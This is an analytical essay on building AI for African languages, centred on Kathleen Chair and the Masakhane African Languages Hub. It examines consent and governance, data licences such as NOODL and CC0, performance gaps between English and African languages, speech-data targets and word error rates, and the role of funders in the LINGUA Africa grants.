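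Somebody still has to hold the veto, and Chair's proposals conflict on this point. In the AI Now transcript she said that projects must talk to "the chief or the village headman who signs off on this exercise". In the same passage she warned that patriarchal norms may keep women away from data collection. The headman may well uphold those norms. Chair's earlier research had found that parents and partners decided when women could go online, and a project that needs a headman's permission risks giving him similar control over whether women take part. Asking women separately, before and after the headman agrees, would reduce that risk.

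### What Te Hiku Media did

In the same podcast episode, Karen Hao, the journalist who wrote *Empire of AI*, described a case in which almost everything went well. Te Hiku Media, a non-profit Māori radio station in New Zealand, had decades of broadcasts in te reo Māori, the Māori language, and wanted learners to hear their elders and follow a transcript. Few people had both the skill and the time to transcribe the archive, so the station decided to build speech recognition.

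According to Hao in Computer Says Maybe, Te Hiku Media first asked the community whether it wanted the tool. Once people agreed, staff explained what data they needed, why, and how they would protect it. They then ran a competition for volunteers to record and transcribe speech, and within days they had enough to train a first model. The model transcribed some of the archive, people corrected its mistakes, and the corrections improved the next model. The station later shared its base model with other Pacific language communities but would not hand the recordings to large technology companies.

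Common Voice also explained the project to volunteers and ran events. The main difference is that Te Hiku Media kept control of the data afterwards. Its licence describes simple open-sourcing as a way for Māori to let others colonise them digitally. Sharing a model but keeping the recordings, as Te Hiku Media chose to do, would suit many African projects, since other communities can build on the model and nobody else holds the recordings.

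The Māori case is less useful for questions about refusal, because Hao described the whole community as supporting the project. Te Hiku Media was also working with one language, a movement to revive it and a station people had trusted for years. Africa has over 2,000 languages, and Kiswahili alone crosses several national borders. Chair was asking what to do when there is no trusted station or when the elders say no, and the Māori project faced neither problem.

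### Who should run the work

AI Now presents Chair in its headings as a champion of "community-led" data collection. She does support it, but she also said in the podcast that it is "not sustainable to always keep everything at community level", a remark missing from the transcript. She is right about this. Elikplim Sabblah, an AI adviser for GIZ in Ghana, told the 2025 forum session that some people in the country were tired of contributing to data collection schemes. Chair wanted linguists, sociologists, schools, governments and African companies to share the work with communities.

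She also wanted state-recognised language councils to take part. A council can speak for a whole language, which one village cannot. But the state behind it may also want to listen to calls, or may favour the majority's language. Official standards have a political history too. Mozilla Foundation's *The Politics of Language* notes that people still dispute the origin of standard Kiswahili and often overlook the colonial part in it. Chair asked only for councils to be "part of the conversations", and they should have about that much power unless speakers can challenge their decisions.

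### Licences that treat users differently

Neither version of the interview includes a proposal about licences, which set the terms on which others may use the data. African researchers and lawyers have done more on licensing. Omino and Chijioke Okorie designed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL) and launched it in Dakar in September 2024. A year later, Dholuo speakers working with Maseno University in Kenya became the first community to use it, according to *NOODL*, a page by CIPIT, the Kenyan law centre that Omino directs. *The Esethu Framework* (2025) introduced a similar licence with a dataset of isiXhosa speech. *GhanaNLP Parallel Corpora* (2026) added extra conditions to a standard non-commercial licence. Other projects kept ordinary open terms. One is *Swivuriso* (2025), a South African speech dataset whose makers acknowledged that such licences often fail to protect local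 control.

| Terms | Example | Who may use the data |
|---|---|---|
| CC0 | Common Voice recordings | Anyone |
| CC BY 4.0 | Swivuriso, South African speech | Anyone who credits the makers |
| NOODL | Dholuo speech | Users in developing countries on open terms; users in high-income countries once they have provided a benefit |
| Esethu | isiXhosa speech | Users in Africa on different terms from everyone else |
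| GhanaNLP's terms | Texts in Ghanaian languages | Researchers, governments and charities; businesses with written permission; no military use |

Under NOODL, whoever provides the dataset decides what the benefit is, which could be money, computing power or training. Omino said the communities she had consulted mostly wanted something lasting that everybody could share, and that royalties did not quite provide this. Her case against full openness is that if everyone gets the data at once, large foreign companies with more computing power will reach the market first, and local companies will have no reason to invest.

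In *NOODL An experiment in equitable data licensing*, a sympathetic study commissioned by the Mozilla Foundation, Tarkowski (2026) found several gaps in the licence. It gives little detail on how benefit-sharing should work, and a community would struggle to detect a breach by a company, let alone take it to court. Chinese AI companies pay nothing because NOODL counts any country outside the World Bank's high-income group as developing. Tarkowski also wrote that only one dataset used the licence, but *Mafoko* (2025), a collection of South African terminology, had already adopted it. A set of Setswana texts in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) later did the same.

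Geography is also only a rough guide to who exploits whom. Govender pointed out that people within African countries extract data too, under the guise of open collaboration. NOODL gives a rich company in Lagos better terms than a Welsh volunteer group with no money.

### The case for open data

Supporters of open data can point to what small groups have done with it. *The Common Voice data ecosystem* (2021) describes speakers of Welsh and of Hakha Chin, a language of Myanmar, who used the shared platform to meet their own needs without waiting for permission. The Rwandan chatbot came about in the same way. A licence that makes users negotiate before using the data would deter some large companies, but it would also deter a student in Europe with a good idea and no budget.

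Sabblah made an African argument for openness at the forum, saying that data and models should be open to all because proverbs and stories have no private owner. His premise fairly describes many oral traditions, but the conclusion does not follow, because a village may share its stories among its members and still object when a stranger sells them.

Restrictive licences also make it harder to pool resources, as Chair wants to do. Van Gassen (2026), in *Open but Incompatible*, checked the licences of more than twenty families of African language data. Creative Commons' share-alike licence requires adaptations to be published on the same terms, so nobody can merge share-alike data with non-commercial data and publish the result. NOODL has its own share-alike rule, and each new licence of this kind makes the problem worse. Van Gassen also found that 402 of the 405 web addresses behind a Congolese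 radio collection were dead. Chair had asked what happens to a dataset when its funding ends, and the simplest protection against losing the data is open terms that let other people keep copies.

Supporters of open licences therefore have the better case on survival and reuse, and NOODL's designers on who profits. Neither kind of licence does much about Chair's other fears. GhanaNLP's ban on military use comes closest, but a security service that taps phones without a warrant is unlikely to follow a licence's terms. Refusal is a separate position, which holds that there should be no dataset to license.

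A community may not get to choose the license for its data. Okorie told Tarkowski that funders have enormous power over how people share African datasets, and that they typically require CC0. The Dholuo speakers chose NOODL in workshops after discussing how they wanted others to use their recordings, but those workshops could have changed very little if a grant had already specified CC0.

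## The case for funding African language AI, 2025 and 2026

Chair spent years asking funders for money before she had funding to distribute. In a 2025 profile for TechCabal, a publication for people in African technology, she described "the song and dance" of convincing funders that African projects had value. She had to prove that she was an expert on her own region and deal with biases too subtle to challenge. "It was just too much," she said, and she took nine months off, which she called a privilege.

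She named no funder and no rejected project, so her complaint is hard to check. She did name a success, a project in the Democratic Republic of Congo that built tools to help women understand their land rights. Demand for funding was also high. The Hub's pilot call in 2025 drew nearly 100 applications from 22 countries, according to TechTrendsKE's *Masakhane Hub Issues Call for Proposals*.

Chair had often been the only African woman on a conference panel. She told TechCabal that she now turns down some invitations so that others can speak, and suggests young researchers to organisers. By then the Hub was preparing its first large grants, and other people would soon be pitching to her for funding.

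### The woman with swollen legs

On 18 March 2026 *The Economist* reported that leading AI models do worse in other languages than in English. In *The value of inclusion of African Languages in AI*, Chair (2026) agreed and argued for the Hub's work as a remedy. She wrote the article for the Hub's website, and AI4D, a British and Canadian programme that funds AI research, republished it on 1 April.

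*The Economist* began with the example of a pregnant woman asking about swollen legs, according to extracts in Startmag's *If you don’t speak English, it’s better not to ask the AI*. A model may warn her about pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure, if she asks in English, but is more likely to tell her not to worry if she asks in Kiswahili. Chair argued that a system that gives reliable advice in English but weaker advice in ChiShona, Hausa or isiZulu is "operating with unequal standards", and that this becomes a risk to patients once clinics use it. She gave no test results for the three languages and no case of a patient being harmed.

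Her argument is persuasive, but equally good answers across languages don't by themselves show that a system is safe. If the English answers got worse, the gap would shrink, but nobody in Harare would be safer. A woman with no doctor nearby may also be better off with an imperfect answer in ChiShona than with none, unless the answer wrongly reassures her. A clinic therefore needs to know how often a system makes dangerous mistakes in each language its patients speak. Chair came close to saying this at the end of the article, where she asked for comparable standards across languages and more money for evaluation.

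### Four causes, and a fifth

Chair listed four technical causes of the gap without explaining them. The first is unbalanced data. African languages make up a tiny share of web text. The 53 that are on Wikipedia together account for less than 5% of its articles, according to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*.

Inefficient tokenisation follows from this. Before a model processes a sentence, a program called a tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are chunks of letters that were common in its training text. If that text was mostly English, English words tend to stay whole and other words break up. "The child is sick" might become four tokens:

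The / child / is / sick

The Kiswahili sentence "Mtoto anaumwa" means the same, but the same tokeniser might split it into six:

M / to / to / an / aum / wa

A tokeniser trained on plenty of Kiswahili might need only three:

Mtoto / ana / umwa

The last split also makes more sense, since "ana" shows that he or she is doing something now and "umwa" means to be ill. Companies charge developers by the token, so in this invented example the two Kiswahili words cost 50% more than the four English ones. *The Economist* said that the same request can cost up to five times as much in another language. Tokenisation's effect on accuracy is less certain than its effect on price, because a model that has seen enough Kiswahili can learn to recombine the pieces.

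Chair did not say whose computing power is limited. A shortage helps explain why a university in Kano can't easily train a better Hausa model than Google's, but it cannot explain the mistakes Google's models make in Hausa, because Google has plenty of computing power.

The last cause she gives is that models reason through translation. Research from May 2025, cited by *The Economist*, found that models often retrieve the answer to a question in English and translate it only at the end, which adds a chance of error. But this also lets a model give a Kiswahili speaker medical facts that appeared only in English in its training data.

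Chair left out cultural knowledge, although in February she had laughed about an AI platform that invented an African-sounding name. *Afri-MCQA* (2026) tested models on 7,500 question-and-answer pairs that native speakers of 15 African languages had written about their own cultures. Models that anyone can download got almost nothing right when asked open-ended questions in an African language about a picture. The models also struggled when the questions were in English, according to *Why models can’t answer if the question is about Africa*, an article from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, and better translation would not fix that.

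Chair was encouraged by research showing that modest amounts of good data help. *The Economist* reported that Tuka Alhanai's team at New York University Abu Dhabi had used such data to raise accuracy in a language by just over five percentage points. It put the gap with English at 12 to 29 points, so a gain of that size would close less than half of even the smallest gap.

### How big the gap is now

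Many published comparisons use models that are already old. In the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, co-written by Hub manager Tajuddeen Gwadabe, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 81.0 in English and 67.0 across 14 African languages. The gap was 22.5 points in mathematics (82.4 against 59.9) but only 3.4 points in working out what a user wanted (87.8 against 84.4). Google's smaller Gemma 3 had a wider average gap, scoring 79.5 in English and 52.6 in the African languages.

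Anthropic's *Multilingual support* reports that the best of the earlier Claude models it covers reached 89.5% of its English score in Kiswahili and 78.9% in Yoruba. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, still says that "Output quality varies by language."

The most relevant recent tests are in Gooey.AI's *Low-Resource Language Evaluations*. Gooey.AI, which connects AI models to make working services, tested 2026 models on spoken health questions. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 by comparing it with an expert's. The best combination of models scored 0.71 in Hausa, 0.59 in Nigerian Fulfulde and 0.55 in Igbo, and took 15 to 23 seconds to reply. These scores are low for health advice, though some of the errors may come from the speech recognition. There was no English score, so the results do not measure a gap between English and these languages.

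In December 2025, however, Gooey.AI found accuracy of 85% to 96% in Kiswahili, Kikuyu and Kinyarwanda, with replies fast enough for a telephone service. New models could often understand text in these languages without the separate translation step that had been needed a few months earlier. Results also depended heavily on the choice of model. In Fulfulde, one combination scored 0.59 and another 0.23.

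Chair is therefore right that a gap remains, and results are still weak for Hausa, one of her three examples. But her claim about African languages is too general, because there are large differences among them. A clinic in Nairobi may already have a usable Kiswahili system, while one in northern Nigeria would be taking a real risk by using a system for Fulfulde.

### What 500 hours can buy

The Hub's main target is 500 hours of recorded speech in each of 50 languages, or 25,000 hours in all. Chair wrote that with 500 hours, the Hub can fine-tune (further train) an existing model to reach "a useful WER close to 10". WER, or word error rate, is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a machine transcript divided by the number of words spoken.

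If a nurse says, "Give the child two spoons of this medicine every morning," and the software writes "ten" instead of "two", it has made one error in ten words, a rate of 10%. If it also leaves out "this" and adds "early" before "morning", it has made three errors and the rate is 30%. Writing only "a child" instead of "the child" would also give 10%, although that mistake is harmless. A rate of 10% may be good enough for searching radio archives but unsafe for recording doses.

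The best support for Chair's figure comes from Kinyarwanda. *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?* (Akera, Nafula and colleagues, 2025) describes training OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper on increasing amounts of recorded Kinyarwanda. The error rate fell to 12.51% with 50 hours, 9.82% with 200 and 8.24% with 500. CLEAR Global's *Lessons from advancing African language AI* reports that a second model reached 9.6% with 500 hours of the same recordings. These were mostly clear recordings of one person at a time, and the test audio lacked the background noise of a busy clinic.

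Other results are much worse, including some for Kinyarwanda itself in *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* (2025).

| Language | Hours of training speech | Word error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 500 | 8.24% | Akera and colleagues |
| Kiswahili | 200 | 9.69% | CLEAR Global |
| isiZulu | 250 | 16.27% | CLEAR Global |
| Kikuyu | 270 | 30.3% | Akera and colleagues |
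| Kinyarwanda, different recordings | 200 | 32.37% | *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* |
| Bemba | 100 | 37.32% | *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* |

None of the weaker results came from 500 hours of speech, so they do not disprove Chair's claim. CLEAR Global estimated that doubling the hours of speech cuts the error rate by 19.2%, but stressed that the figure was only illustrative. If it held for isiZulu, going from 250 to 500 hours would cut the error rate to about 13%, and reaching 10% would take roughly 1,200 hours.

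Poor recordings and transcripts can waste many of those hours. CLEAR Global found that some Kikuyu audio had no transcript and that letters such as ũ were stored in two different ways. Akera and colleagues linked 38.6% of their worst Kikuyu results to noisy or unclear reference transcripts, so the software may sometimes have been right and the transcript wrong. Chair's figure is realistic for a language with clean, consistent data, but she presented it as if it applied to all 50.

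### Fifty languages or five hundred

African Next Voices is a comparable speech project led by Maseno University in Kenya, the University of Pretoria and Data Science Nigeria, with support from the Gates Foundation. By September 2025 it had collected 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages and opened them to developers, according to Semafor's *Researchers work to bridge AI language gap in Africa* (2025). That is also an average of 500 hours a language, so the Hub's per-language target has a precedent, but its overall target is nearly three times as large.

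Recording 500 hours of speech yields fewer than 500 hours of training data. *Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP* (2025) describes the Bambara part of African Next Voices, for which a team in Mali recorded 612 hours from 512 speakers. The version cut into short clips contains about 423 hours. If the Hub lost the same share, it would need to record about 36,000 hours to end up with 25,000. The Malian team also chose fairly uniform speech to make training easier, and left out much of the regional variation and language mixing of everyday speech.

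The Masakhane African Languages Hub chose 50 languages because they have many speakers. *From Data to Impact*, a presentation by Hub staff Gwadabe and Taban, puts the total at nearly one billion, out of 1.5 billion people in Africa. This seems to be the basis for the Hub's stated goal of empowering "one billion Africans by 2029". But these speakers may not all have a phone, want the tools or benefit from them.

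There is a case for spreading the hours across more languages. In Kinyarwanda, the first 50 hours brought the error rate down to 12.51%, and the next 450 lowered it by only about four more points. At 50 hours each, 25,000 hours would cover 500 languages. That would fit Chair's February warning that favouring some languages can worsen political tension. But Bemba and Ewe still had error rates above 30% after 100 hours, and a poor tool in 500 languages might help fewer people than a good one in 50. The Hub could start each language with 50 hours and decide from the results where to use the rest.

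It also matters whose speech is recorded. In January 2026, when the Hub invited proposals for 50 languages, Chair called it a chance to "center marginalized groups such as women, rural communities, and the elderly", according to HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative to scale AI* (2026). A target for hours of speech does not ensure this, since 500 hours of recordings of young men in a capital city would meet it.

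### Tests for 100 languages and tools for 20,000 women

The Hub also plans benchmarks, or standard tests, for up to 100 African languages. These may be more useful than many of the recordings, because without them nobody can tell whether a system is safe in a given language. FLORES-200, a set of translated sentences that many researchers use for testing, covers 57 African languages. The new tests will need upkeep. CLEAR Global warned that test questions can end up in companies' training data, which inflates the scores.

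Project ECHO, short for Enhancing Communications for Her Opportunities, is smaller and closer to Chair's earlier research. The Hub will support four AI projects that help women earn a living or deal with low-risk health matters. Chair wrote that at least 20,000 "unique women" will "meaningfully benefit", an average of 5,000 per project. The limit to low-risk health is sensible while the answers are still unreliable, though it probably rules out a tool for the woman with swollen legs.

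Chair did not define a meaningful benefit. It should include earning more or getting to a clinic sooner, but not opening an app once. Even counting the women will be difficult because, as Chair knows from her work on the gender digital divide, women share phones and partners sometimes control them. The projects would need to interview women before and after they use the tool, and compare them with similar women who did not have it. The 20,000 women are more than enough for the "rigorous evaluation" Chair promised.

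### Following the Hub's money

Two months after Chair advised people to "follow the money", she named the Hub's own funding partners: the Gates Foundation, Google.org, Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, Britain's foreign ministry and Canada's International Development Research Centre. Google and Microsoft sell AI products and can use open African data to improve them.

Meta, which is not on Chair's list, has already benefited from this kind of data. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), the paper on its speech recognition system for more than 1,600 languages, lists its partners' data, including the African Next Voices recordings, which a charity helped pay for. Meta released the system openly, and Gooey.AI used it in its best Fulfulde combination, so people building services for Africans benefited too.

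The Gates Foundation has an unusually large role. It supports the Hub, African Next Voices, CLEAR Global's research on how many hours a language needs and Gooey.AI's tests of the finished systems. Much of the evidence on whether the foundation is spending its money well therefore comes from people it has paid. This does not make the findings wrong, and one of them, that gains are small after 200 hours, weakens the case for paying for very large datasets.

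Neither Chair nor the Hub appears to have answered this point directly. Her closest reply is her statement in April that the Hub is preparing guidance on licensing, attribution and safeguarding, because more data will not solve the problem "if governance is overlooked". She could also have argued that somebody has to pay when governments will not. That would justify taking Google's money, but not letting Google choose the projects.

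### The LINGUA Africa awards

This question of who chooses came up with LINGUA Africa, an open call that offered grants of up to $250,000. The Masakhane African Languages Hub took the applications and says it leads the initiative in collaboration with the Gates Foundation, Microsoft and Google.org. Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* presents the four as joint founders and thanks the other three for their support "throughout the evaluation and selection process". The Hub therefore led the call, but its funders seem to have helped pick the winners. Publishing who scored the proposals, and on what criteria, would show how large a part the funders played.

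The Hub announced 26 awards at the Deep Learning Indaba in Lagos in August 2026. Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026) reports more than 800 applications from 64 countries, 85% of them from Africa. About 3% of applications succeeded. Some winners receive cash and computing power, and others receive only computing power, which addresses one of Chair's four causes.

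At least ten of the projects concern health. The World Health Organization's project includes Hausa and isiZulu. ChiShona appears only in a project with community newsrooms. Arusha Technical College is building a dataset of Tanzanian Sign Language, and HausaNLP is adapting speech recognition to four Hausa dialects. Ushahidi, a Kenyan organisation, is working on Tjwao and Doma, which would probably never appear on a list of the 50 largest languages.

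In Microsoft's announcement, Chair said that the money would enable "African led AI solutions". The Hub's January call was for organisations based in Africa, but five of the 26 winners have addresses elsewhere (three in the United States, one in France and one in the United Arab Emirates). An address is only a rough guide to who leads a project, since Africans abroad may lead some of the five, and the World Health Organization is listed as Kenyan. The Hub could easily publish who leads each project and where the money is spent.

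Chair's comments on the awards were short, and no full talk by her after February 2026 seems to be publicly available. She may be giving her place on panels to others, as she told TechCabal, or the organisers may not have published the recordings.

One of the grants went to Africa Care Operating System, a Ghanaian company creating clinical language resources in Twi, Ga and Ewe. Its work could help check her 500-hour figure. In the 2025 benchmarking study, Whisper still got more than 30% of words wrong in Ewe after 100 hours of training.
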